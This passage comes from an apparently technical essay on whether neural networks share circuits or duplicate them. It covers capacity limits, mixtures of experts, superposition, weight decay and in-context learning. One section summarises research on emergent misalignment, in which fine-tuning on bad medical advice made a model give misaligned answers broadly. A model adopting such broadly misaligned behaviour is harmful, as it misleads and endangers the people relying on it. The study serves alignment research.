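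Morris and colleagues found a matching pattern when they trained models on web text. Models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. Double descent began when the information in the data exceeded that capacity, and beyond that point performance on new text improved rapidly. Morris and colleagues mention one theory, that a model at capacity must share information between examples to fit more in. Scarce capacity would then push models to share, as the spare-capacity argument supposes. Jermyn's result suggests that repetition may also contribute, because a larger dataset repeats each pattern more often. But the change in the text experiments tracked the ratio of data to capacity across models of different sizes, which is hard to explain by repetition alone.

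Very large models could be closer to the threshold. If Kimi K3 had trained on as many tokens as Qwen3, it would have had about 13 training tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 10 trillion bits, or 0.28 bits per token. Under the one-bit assumption, storing the training data would take 3.6 times the model's capacity, compared with 520 times for Llama 3 8B. This estimate is rough because the random-string measurements come from models with at most 20 million parameters, and Kimi K3 may have trained on many more tokens than Qwen3.

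A model can also leave some of its capacity unused. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many exposures to store a fact well, and much of the information in a web corpus appears only a few times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database. It also cites evidence that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. A larger model may therefore reach a lower loss partly because it learns more from each example, so its advantage does not prove that the smaller model had used all its capacity.

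### Room for a few extra copies

A model can have too little capacity for the whole corpus and still have plenty for a particular routine. In the earlier example, three separate planners took 17 million more parameters than a shared one. That is 0.2% of the parameters in Llama 3 8B and 0.0006% of those in Kimi K3.

At 2 bits each, those parameters could instead store about 34 million bits, enough for some 600,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. In a model that is short of capacity, duplication therefore leaves less room for other things. But a model that has already learned the common facts would mostly use the extra room for rare ones, and each rare fact lowers the average loss very little. The pressure to merge three planners could therefore exist but be too weak to have much effect.

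Some routines may be much smaller than the imagined planner. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, each MLP neuron has 12,288 weights, so an extra copy of a hundred neurons would use about 1.2 million weights, or 0.015% of the model. This estimate excludes any attention heads the routine needs, and planning probably requires more components than grammatical agreement.

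Widespread duplication would take a substantial number of parameters. Suppose that a model has a thousand routines of this size and keeps ten copies of each instead of one. The 9,000 extra copies would need about 11 billion parameters, which is more than Llama 3 8B has but only 0.4% of Kimi K3's total. An 8-billion-parameter model would have room to duplicate some routines, and one with trillions of parameters could duplicate far more. In this limited sense, the third premise becomes more plausible with scale, even though neither model could store its whole corpus.

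### Mixtures of experts

Many recent large models, including three of the four in the table, are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces most or all of these MLPs with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. Kimi K3 has 896 and uses about 16. How much such a model can store depends on its total parameters, but the computation it does for each token depends on its active parameters, the ones used for that token.

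This design can cause duplication for a reason unrelated to spare parameters. If the router sends road problems to one expert and calendar problems to another, calendar problems can't use a planning step inside the first expert. Either the second expert has to learn the same step, or the model has to learn it in a part that both kinds of problem use. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a few large experts tend to relearn common capabilities in several of them. It discusses this problem in connection with Mixtral, an early open model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token.

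Designers responded with smaller, more numerous experts and with shared experts, which process every token regardless of what the router decides. A shared expert can learn common computation once, so the routed experts need not each learn it. EMO has one shared expert and 127 routed experts in each layer. A baseline with the same architecture, trained on 1 trillion tokens, consistently beat OLMoE, an older model trained on 5 trillion tokens of the same data. The shared expert may have contributed, but the baseline also had about twice as many total parameters as OLMoE and two changes to how it rescales activations. The comparison does not measure how much repetition the shared expert removed.

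Extra experts seem to add room for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, even though they used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Models with experts often perform worse than ordinary models of the same total size, and Allen-Zhu and Li argue that poor storage is probably not the reason. The weakness may instead lie in reasoning, which depends more on how much computation the model can apply to each token, though this is an inference because their experiment did not measure reasoning.

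*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) adds indirect support. It reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. In one set of models, total parameters rose to 765 million while active parameters stayed at about 82 million. Extra storage that each token barely uses would make repeated examples easier to memorize.

In the planning example, adding experts makes room for separate planners without giving any one of them more computation. A mixture of experts therefore has more room for several narrow searches than its active parameter count suggests. However, its attention heads, residual stream and shared experts still serve all tokens, and a unified search could use those.

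### Superposition as a sign of scarcity

Researchers have also looked for signs of scarce capacity inside networks. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The pentagon in Henighan and colleagues' experiment is an example, with five features in two dimensions. Features that are active together can interfere with one another, so superposition works best when most features are absent most of the time.

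A network with enough neurons for all its features would not need to pack them in this way, so widespread superposition would suggest that neurons are scarce. The main evidence for superposition came from neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things. A paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a neuron in an image classifier, Inception v1, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another neuron, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But superposition is only one possible cause of such neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three others, including features that lie at right angles to one another but do not line up with individual neurons.

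In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. He reported that improving the architecture of Inception v1 made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. If the same number of neurons can be easy to interpret, a shortage of neurons cannot be what made them hard to interpret before. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activations separately.

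Cammarata also trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. The small versions therefore lost detail but did not combine unrelated things. If the same is true of language models, larger ones may use much of their extra capacity for finer distinctions, which would leave less for copies of existing circuits.

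*Media Monitor* (2026), citing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, supports part of Cammarata's case. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to prompts about both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, because the answer in both cases is "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The same neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions,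 so the result is evidence against one kind of mixing but doesn't rule out superposition.

Superposition may also be more common in some parts of a network than in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where many components must share a limited number of dimensions, but not among MLP neurons. She is describing models that are close to full capacity, and adds that a big enough network would not need superposition at all. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat superposition as a way for models to fit in more circuits. They point out that even perfectly clear features would have to pass through the narrow residual stream. Neurons without superposition are therefore weak evidence of spare capacity, because the model could be short of capacity elsewhere.

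A more direct test of spare capacity is whether larger models leave more of their neurons idle. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, choosing them afresh on each forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but it needed more neurons in total (286,000 compared with about 14,000). The number of neurons needed also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary transformers.

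The falling share does not mean that most of a large model is spare, because a neuron that one token does not need may be essential for another. The rising number shows that large models use many of their additional neurons. Some of these may perform new functions, while others may be clones, like those in Doimo and colleagues' image classifiers, or belong to circuits duplicated across tasks.

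## Why training can favour sharing even when there is room to spare

The spare-capacity argument depends on scarcity being the only significant pressure towards shared circuits. If ordinary training creates another such pressure, a model could have room for three planners and still end up with one shared planner. Weight decay may create this pressure, and so may some circuits forming faster than others.

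### The cost of separate neurons under weight decay

Consider a network with one hidden layer and one output for each task. It computes

f(x) = Σ v_k max(0, w_k · x), summed over neurons k.

Here x is the input, w_k lists the input weights of neuron k, and v_k lists its output weights, one per task. If a task does not use the neuron, its entry in v_k is zero. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to

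½ Σ (‖w_k‖² + ‖v_k‖²),

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Doubling a neuron's input weights doubles its activation, so halving its output weights at the same time leaves the network's answers unchanged. The penalty does change. A neuron whose input vector has length 4 and whose output vector has length 1 contributes ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. If both vectors have length 2, it contributes ½(4 + 4) = 4. The penalty is always lowest when the two lengths are equal, and it then equals their product. It is convenient to write every neuron with an input vector of length 1 and move the remaining size into its output weights, which gives

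cost = Σ ‖v_k‖.

*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to show that weight decay encourages tasks to share neurons. Suppose 100 tasks all need the same feature with a weight of 1. The table compares four ways to provide that feature.

| Arrangement | Neurons | Length of each output vector | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate neuron for each task | 100 | 1 | 100 |
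| One neuron for every ten tasks | 10 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 31.6 |
| One neuron for all tasks | 1 | √100 = 10 | 10 |
| Ten clones, each giving every task a tenth of the feature | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Sharing one neuron incurs a tenth of the penalty of using separate ones. The last row shows that under weight decay, ten clones incur the same penalty as one neuron, whereas ten neurons that each serve different tasks incur three times as much. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that in a sufficiently wide network of this kind, the lowest possible penalty depends on the total output weight attached to each feature, not on how many neurons carry it. This fits the image classifiers of Doimo and colleagues, in which clones formed even though training included weight decay.

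This comparison does not depend on the network's width. Neurons with zero weights add nothing to the penalty, so even with a million spare neurons, the penalty is still 100 for separate neurons and 10 for a shared one. Shenouda and colleagues also show that, with N training examples and D outputs, widening the network beyond N² or ND neurons, whichever is smaller, cannot lower the penalized loss further. For 1,000 examples and 100 tasks, that limit is 100,000 neurons.

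Training can favour merging neurons even when they are not identical. Shenouda and colleagues consider two neurons that serve different tasks and have similar input weights. Using one of them for both tasks may change the answers slightly, but if both output weights are 1, it also reduces the weight-decay penalty from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41. If the input weights are close enough, this reduction outweighs the loss of accuracy. How close they must be depends on the data and the strength of the weight decay. The theorem does not apply to neurons that perform the same computation with very different input weights, as neurons in a road planner and a calendar planner might.

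If two neurons have identical input weights, they can also merge gradually. Each can take over a little of the other's task, which lowers the weight decay penalty at every step without changing the network's outputs. In the end, each neuron supplies half the signal for each task. Weight decay can therefore make the two neurons identical without removing either.

In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) examine two tasks, an auxiliary one with plenty of data and a main one with less. The penalty on each feature is then √(a² + m²), where a and m are its weights in the auxiliary and main tasks. They trained small networks on 1,024 examples of the auxiliary task and varying numbers of examples of the main one. When the tasks needed the same features, networks trained on both did better on new examples of the main task than networks trained on it alone.

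They also found a direct trade-off between reusing features and relying on only a few. Suppose the auxiliary task already uses ten features with a weight of 1 each. If the main task uses one of them with a weight of 1, the weight-decay penalty rises by √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. If it uses all ten with a weight of 0.1, the penalty rises by only 0.05. Weight decay can thus encourage a network to use many existing features a little for a new task, even if a single one would be enough, so the shared computation may not look like one tidy circuit.

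### The cost of translating tasks into a common format

In these calculations, a task can use a shared neuron without translating anything. A shared planner would need roads and calendars in a common format. To illustrate how this changes the comparison, suppose that each separate feature costs 1 and that sharing adds an interface cost of a for each of T tasks. Separate features then cost T in total, and a shared one costs √T + aT. Sharing is cheaper when

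a < 1 − 1/√T.

Sharing has a lower total penalty than separate computation only when the interface penalty per task is below a limit, which is 0.5 for 4 tasks and 0.9 for 100. With three planning tasks and an interface penalty of 0.1, the total is 2.03 for sharing and 3 for separate planning. If the interface penalty is 0.5, the total for sharing rises to 3.23, so separate planning is better. With ten tasks and the same interface penalty, sharing is better again, at 8.16 compared with 10. The limit rises with the number of tasks, but sharing is never better if translating a task adds as much penalty as solving it separately.

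The inequality treats a whole circuit as one feature and assumes the same interface penalty for every task, so its exact thresholds should not be applied to real models. But it shows how weight decay could favour sharing in principle and still fail to produce it in practice. In the adding networks of Csordás and colleagues, for example, *a* may have been too high.

### Wide networks and the lazy regime

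A pressure towards sharing that does not depend on width should persist however wide a network becomes. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021) prove that it does when training finds the lowest possible penalized loss, in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*. By their definition, a network can benefit from learning several tasks only if removing the data for one task can change what the network learns about another.

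In one of their examples, each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the first task, the answer is x₂. The second task has four examples, which fit the rule x₂/2 but also fit x₁ and any weighted average of the two. With very weak weight decay, a wide network trained only on the second task learns

(x₁ + 2x₂)/5,

while one trained on both tasks learns x₂/2 for the second. Given the new input (5, 0), the first network answers 1 and the second answers 0. The first task has made a rule based on x₂ cheaper for the second. Heiss and colleagues give a numerical illustration of the saving. If two outputs already depend on a feature with a strength of 100 each, a third can depend on it with a strength of 1 for an additional cost of only 0.0035. With a new feature, the additional cost would be 1.

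Some other theories of infinitely wide networks predict no such effect. They describe the lazy regime, in which training barely changes the features that the hidden neurons compute, and the network learns mainly by changing how it combines its random initial features. In the feature-learning regime, the features change to suit the tasks.

The penalty formula shows why the lazy regime removes the pressure to share. If the features are fixed, training changes only the output weights, and weight decay penalizes their squares. When 100 tasks each need a weight of 1, the penalty is 100 × 1² = 100 whether they all use the same feature or each uses a different one. Heiss and colleagues show that, in infinite-width limits of this kind, data for one task cannot affect the answers to another.

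A wide network's regime depends on its parameterization, meaning how the initial weights, outputs and step sizes change with width. Suppose a network sums the contributions of n neurons and divides by √n. If all the contributions move in the same direction, each has to change by only 1/√n to change the output by 1. With a million neurons, that is 0.001, so the features can stay almost the same. If the network instead divides by n, each contribution has to change by 1, however many neurons there are. Heiss and colleagues cite a result by Yang and Hu that gradient descent can learn features even in infinitely wide networks with a suitable set-up.

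Making a network wider can therefore preserve the pressure to share or remove it, depending on how designers scale the rest of training. Real networks have finite width and can fall between the two regimes. Heiss and colleagues' theorem also describes the best solution under weight decay, which gradient descent may not reach in ordinary training.

### Shared pathways learn faster

Apart from weight decay's effect on the penalty for a shared circuit, learning speed influences which circuit forms. *The Neural Race Reduction*, by Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), provides a mathematical counterpart to Pope's idea that a combined attention head would prevail because more examples strengthen it.

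Saxe and colleagues studied networks with M kinds of input and M kinds of output. A rough analogy is a system that identifies objects through any of ten cameras and reports them on any of ten screens. Each camera-screen pair is a task, so there are M² = 100 tasks, all with the same underlying mapping from objects to answers. The network could use a separate internal pathway for each pair or one shared pathway for all of them.

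The networks have gates that switch pathways on and off, but the computation within a pathway is linear, which makes it possible to calculate how fast each one learns. For a pathway that serves P tasks,

τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₂B₁ (S − B₂B₁²D),

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² (S − B₂B₁²D).

B₁ is the strength of the weights that lead into and out of the pathway, and B₂ is the strength of the weights inside it. The expression in brackets is the remaining error. S and D describe patterns in the data, and τ sets the time scale.

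If M = 10, there are 100 tasks, so P/M² is 0.01 for a pathway that serves one task and 1 for a pathway that serves all of them. From the same starting point, the weights inside the shared pathway initially learn 100 times faster, and the weights leading into and out of it learn 10 times faster. As the shared pathway reduces the error, less is left to train the separate pathways. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race in which the pathway with the most sharing tends to dominate. The shared pathway has this advantage because it receives more training signal, so the advantage does not depend on a shortage of neurons.

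They also trained networks on only some of the pairings. When they included about 40% of the possible outputs for each input, the shared pathway reliably dominated, and the networks could handle unseen pairings. With far fewer pairings, the shared pathway's speed advantage was too small for it to dominate, and error on unseen pairings was large. They found a similar threshold in experiments with transformed images, including 1,600 tasks based on small colour photographs and 10,000 based on handwritten digits.

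Networks learned the pairings in their training data whether their initial weights were small or large, but only networks with small initial weights could handle new pairings. Large initial weights put the networks in the lazy regime, where they represented the same item differently for each kind of input.

The race has been analysed only for a simplified case. In most of the analysis, the researchers chose in advance which gates would open for each task, so the networks did not have to learn where to send information. Csordás and colleagues thought their networks failed to share an adder because they had trouble learning this. Separate pathways could also win the race if they started out much stronger than shared ones.

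The speed advantage also depends on training the tasks together. In the digit-recognition experiments, Csordás and colleagues trained on one task at a time, so no pathway could learn from several tasks at once. Once separate circuits have eliminated the error, the speed advantage gives no reason to merge them. Weight decay could still merge them, since it continues to act after the error is gone.

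### Shared neurons and shared routines

The theorems about weight decay mostly concern tasks that use the same inputs. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) defines tasks as different sets of labels for the same data points. For example, a photograph might have one label for the animal in it and another for the weather. Heiss and colleagues allow each task to have its own examples, but the inputs still have a common format. Route planning and meeting scheduling lack a common format, since a language model receives them as different words in different positions.

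Nakhleh and colleagues also show that unrelated tasks can share neurons. They studied networks that take a single number as input and must fit N data points exactly for each task. With two or more tasks, the solution with the smallest weights almost always connects neighbouring points with straight lines. It needs at most N − 1 neurons, and every task can use all of them. Each neuron marks a place where the outputs can bend, and one output may bend up where another bends down, so two tasks can share a neuron without sharing a routine. For planning, this kind of theorem is better evidence that tasks share a feature, such as distance from the goal, than that they share a whole procedure for choosing and revising steps.

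Most of these results apply to networks with one hidden layer. Shenouda and colleagues extend the cost formula to ReLU layers within deeper networks. Heiss and colleagues show that more layers give tasks more to share, including complicated features built in several stages. But their networks have no attention heads, which a planner in a transformer would probably need.

Gradient descent may also fail to find the solution with the smallest weights. Lippl and Lindsey assume that it does find this solution, as an approximation, and give several arguments for why this is reasonable. With a loss commonly used for classification, many networks move towards solutions that meet the basic mathematical conditions for having the smallest weights, even without weight decay. However, this result describes training that continues indefinitely, and a solution can meet those conditions without having the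 smallest weights. The results on initial weights also show that two networks can fit the same data while only one learns shared features.

### Weight decay in language models

Weight decay may act differently in language models, which are trained on most of their data only about once. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, 2023) argue that in this setting it works mainly by changing the effective learning rate, which is the step size relative to the size of the weights. A step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so weight decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping the weights small.

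D'Angelo and colleagues tested this by training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with weight decay and recording how the effective learning rate changed. They then trained it without weight decay, adjusting the step size to reproduce the same effective learning rate. The loss followed the same course in both runs, as long as the calculations used full numerical precision. At the lower precision that developers commonly use, weight decay still helped prevent sudden failures.

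Other experiments found mixed effects of weight decay on training speed. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), models with a billion parameters gained nothing from weight decay in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, and they learned faster without it. But *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that strong weight decay can considerably speed up short training runs. A setting of 0.5 did better than 0.1 in most of its comparisons, but not in the longest runs, which used 16.8 billion tokens.

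These studies measured the loss, but two models can have the same loss and use different circuits. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) also examined the insides of their models, which had up to 4 billion parameters and were trained with different strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay reduced the gap between the loss on training data and on new data. It also lowered the rank of the matrices in the attention heads, so these matrices used fewer independent directions. Weight decay can therefore affect what models learn, as well as how fast they learn it, even when they see their data about once.

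At its common default of 0.1, weight decay had little effect on the attention matrices, which had nearly the highest rank possible. At 1.0, the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to fell by about half in one model, but the matrices that determine what information it copies changed little. Lower rank could mean that tasks share directions, but it could also mean that the model has discarded details that only one task needs.

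Models trained with stronger weight decay also learned new tasks better during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. In one comparison, the model trained with a weight decay of 0.3 had a slightly higher loss before fine-tuning than the model trained with 0.1 (2.621 versus 2.609), but did noticeably better afterwards. Han and colleagues suggest that weight decay encourages broad patterns that models can use for new tasks. This would fit the shared-payoff argument, but their experiments did not test whether the models used the same circuits for new and old tasks.

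The best strength of weight decay depends on the length of training. When Han and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, settings between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest loss. At 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than the higher settings they tried. Many models, including Llama 3 8B, are trained on far more tokens per parameter than that. If their developers choose the setting that gives the lowest loss, weight decay may be too weak to create much pressure to share.

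### Small weights and short descriptions

Weight decay favours solutions with small weights, which need not have short descriptions, so it would be misleading to summarize these results by saying that training prefers simple solutions. For example, a hundred different neurons with output weights of 1 take much more space to describe than a single neuron with an output weight of 1,000, but their total penalty is 100 rather than 1,000.

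In another example, a single task has four data points, with inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 and correct outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. One solution rises steadily to a peak at 1.5 and then falls, so it has one bend, where the slope changes by 2. Another rises to 1, stays flat until 2 and then falls, so it has two bends, where the slope changes by 1 each time. In the networks of Nakhleh and colleagues, the penalty on a single-task solution is the sum of these changes, so both solutions have a penalty of 2 even though the first needs fewer neurons. With several tasks, the solution with the lowest penalty is generally not the one with the fewest neurons.

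Arguments that training will produce learned search often assume that one search procedure has a shorter description than many rules of thumb. The results on weight decay do not show that this kind of simplicity favours sharing. A compact planner might need large weights to compare options sharply or to keep errors from building up over several steps. A large collection of rules with small weights could then incur a smaller weight decay penalty.

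### A comparison of narrow and general fine-tuning

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues test these ideas with a fine-tuning experiment that directly compares a general solution with a narrow one in a language model. They investigate emergent misalignment, asking why fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one area makes it behave badly in others too.

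Researchers fine-tuned a model with 48 layers on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. When they added good advice on other subjects, the model remained broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

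They succeeded by penalizing changes to the model's answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. They compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of change to layer 24. One added a single vector to the layer's activations, and the other two added small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, of rank 32 and rank 1.

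The general solution fitted the medical data better with smaller changes. The researchers scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm (the overall size of the added parameters) to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. The general solution was also more stable. When the researchers mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the added parameters, the narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three set-ups. When they removed the penalty on other subjects and continued training, narrow models became generally misaligned.

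Lack of room can't easily explain these results, because the narrow solution fitted into the same vector or adapter as the general one. Training still moved away from the narrow solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found a similar pattern across 29 variations of the learning rate for one model and one kind of data. None produced a model that was better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss.

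Readers of the post by Turner, Soligo and colleagues suggested that the general solution might have a lower loss because a generally misaligned model can give bad advice without first identifying whether a question is medical. A narrow model, which has to make this distinction, may classify a question about jaw pain as medical with only 95% confidence, and so assign a lower probability to the bad advice in the training data. Another reader pointed out that the narrow solution came from training with an extra penalty, which would probably raise its loss on medical questions. The penalty makes the comparison of losses less informative, but it does not explain why narrow models became general again after it was removed.

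The experiment is only partly analogous to sharing a planner. Route planning and meeting scheduling both require correct plans, so a shared planner has to work for both. During ordinary fine-tuning, nothing in the medical data penalized bad advice on other subjects, so the model could become generally misaligned without increasing its training loss. The model had also probably learned a broad concept of bad behaviour before fine-tuning began. The results show that training can favour reusing such a concept over adding a condition to it, but they do not explain why the model formed one broad concept rather than several narrow ones.

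The amount of data also mattered. Turner, Soligo and colleagues could produce narrow models without the extra penalty by training repeatedly on very few examples, although these models gave bad medical advice much less often. This worked with about four examples for the rank-1 adapter, which sometimes became generally misaligned with five, and with between 15 and 25 for the rank-32 adapter. The larger adapter could therefore stay narrow with more examples, as the spare-capacity argument would predict, but both adapters learned the general solution when trained on thousands.

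## How the number and variety of tasks decide between general and task-specific solutions

The number of tasks in training, like the number of examples in the fine-tuning experiments, can decide whether a network learns a narrow solution or a general one. Most researchers who study this train small transformers for in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the input without changing the parameters. A network can learn a memorizing solution, which stores the training tasks and uses the examples to identify the current one. Or it can learn a general solution, which computes the answer from the examples themselves and so also handles new tasks of the same kind.

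If limited capacity were the only significant pressure towards general circuits, the general solution should replace task-specific ones when the network has no capacity left to add more of them. If the shared-payoff argument is right, this could happen much earlier.

### Scrambled digits

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, created thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every image in the same random way and shuffled the labels, so a 3 might be labeled "7" in one task and "2" in another.

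The first experiment trained an MLP that saw a single image at a time. The number of tasks it could fit rose in proportion to its size, but it could not handle new ones. A separate circuit for each task would produce this pattern, but so would a shared circuit for recognizing digits, because the network would still have to store how to unmix the pixels for each task.

They then trained a transformer to classify an image after seeing a series of labeled images from the same task. With few training tasks, the transformer memorized them and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify the task, but this helped only on tasks it had trained on. A large enough transformer trained on at least 8,192 tasks improved with each example even on new tasks. After 99 examples, it correctly classified 74% of digits and 62% of images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of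 clothing pictures it had not trained on, where guessing would give 10%.

The size of a network's state predicted how well it learned from examples better than its parameter count did. The state is the information about earlier examples that the network can use when it makes a prediction. Architectures with the same state size performed about equally well, even when their parameter counts differed greatly. Transformers have a large state because their attention heads can access every earlier example in every layer. An LSTM has to compress earlier examples into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the one in this experiment classified only 25% of digits correctly. Adding experts to a model increases its parameters but not its state, so on this evidence it should help in-context learning less than enlarging the state would.

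More tasks also made the general solution slower to find, because they lengthened a plateau in training where the loss barely fell. The plateau lasted about 35,000 steps in one run, and some networks were still on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same labels for part of the data at every step. The network memorized this easy part first and then found the general solution, so memorizing can sometimes be a step towards generalizing.

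### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose tasks for which they could calculate exactly the best memorizing solution and the best general solution. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, w. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers x and a target y = w · x plus random noise, and had to predict each target from its x and the examples before it.

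A network that has stored the M training tasks, w₁ to w_M, can estimate the hidden weights as an average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Here j runs over the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. The general solution is a standard statistical method, ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

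where X and y contain the examples and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression uses no stored tasks, and no other method does better on new tasks drawn from the same random distribution.

When Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer on up to about 64 tasks, its answers closely matched the memorizing formula. With more tasks, its answers moved towards ridge regression. To find where the switch happens, the researchers kept the number of tasks fixed and added more training examples of each. With 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, the extra examples favoured memorizing. With 2¹⁵ = 32,768, they brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though more training on the same tasks might be expected to favour memorizing. The task-diversity threshold for this model therefore lies between these two numbers.

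Above the threshold, the transformer had a higher training loss than the memorizing formula would have had. It may have had too few parameters to store so many tasks precisely, and so stored blurred versions of them. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the stored tasks in the formula by whatever amount worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks, so imprecise memory does not fully explain its success. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. The lower threshold suggests that a shortage of parameters is not the only thing that pushes the transformer towards the general solution.

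The threshold rose only moderately as the tasks became more complicated, from about 2¹⁴ for tasks with 8 weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. For every new task to have a close match, the number of training tasks would have to grow exponentially with the number of weights, so the transformer could not have succeeded by finding a near-copy among them.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

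Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, developed a formula to explain why a network would adopt a solution with a higher training loss and to predict whether it would keep that solution if training continued. They tested it on regression, on classification and on a task in which the network receives a series of coloured balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next colour. In the urn task, the memorizing predictor stores the mixture of colours in every training urn and weights each urn by how well its mixture fits the draws. The general predictor counts the colours drawn so far and adds one to each count.

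Suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and all other balls were blue. A new urn produces 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. These draws are about a trillion times more likely from the first training urn than from the second, so the memorizing predictor gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. The general predictor gives it a chance of 61/102, or about 60%. When the draws come from a training urn, the memorizing predictor has the advantage because it only has to identify which urn it is.

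Wurgaft and colleagues treat a network's answers as a weighted average of the two predictors. The log odds of the memorizing predictor are

η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

If η is positive, the memorizing predictor has more weight. The first term depends on the number of training steps, N, and on how far the memorizing predictor's loss on the training tasks, L_M, falls below L_G. The second term depends on the complexity of each predictor, K_M and K_G. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed each predictor's code and its stored data with several standard programs and used the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor's file must describe every urn, so it grows with the number of tasks. The researchers fitted the remaining constants, α, β and γ, to the networks' answers.

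Early in training, N is small and the complexity term favours the general predictor. As training continues, the loss term grows and can eventually outweigh the complexity term, which favours memorizing. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks did drift back towards memorizing, and their performance on new tasks got worse.

Additional tasks delay the drift toward the memorizing predictor because they make that predictor more complex. They also reduce its advantage in loss, because the urns it has stored cover more of the possible mixtures. The delay grew faster than the number of tasks. To observe the drift, the researchers trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million steps with 256, and 10 million with 512. According to the formula, the drift may never happen if the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

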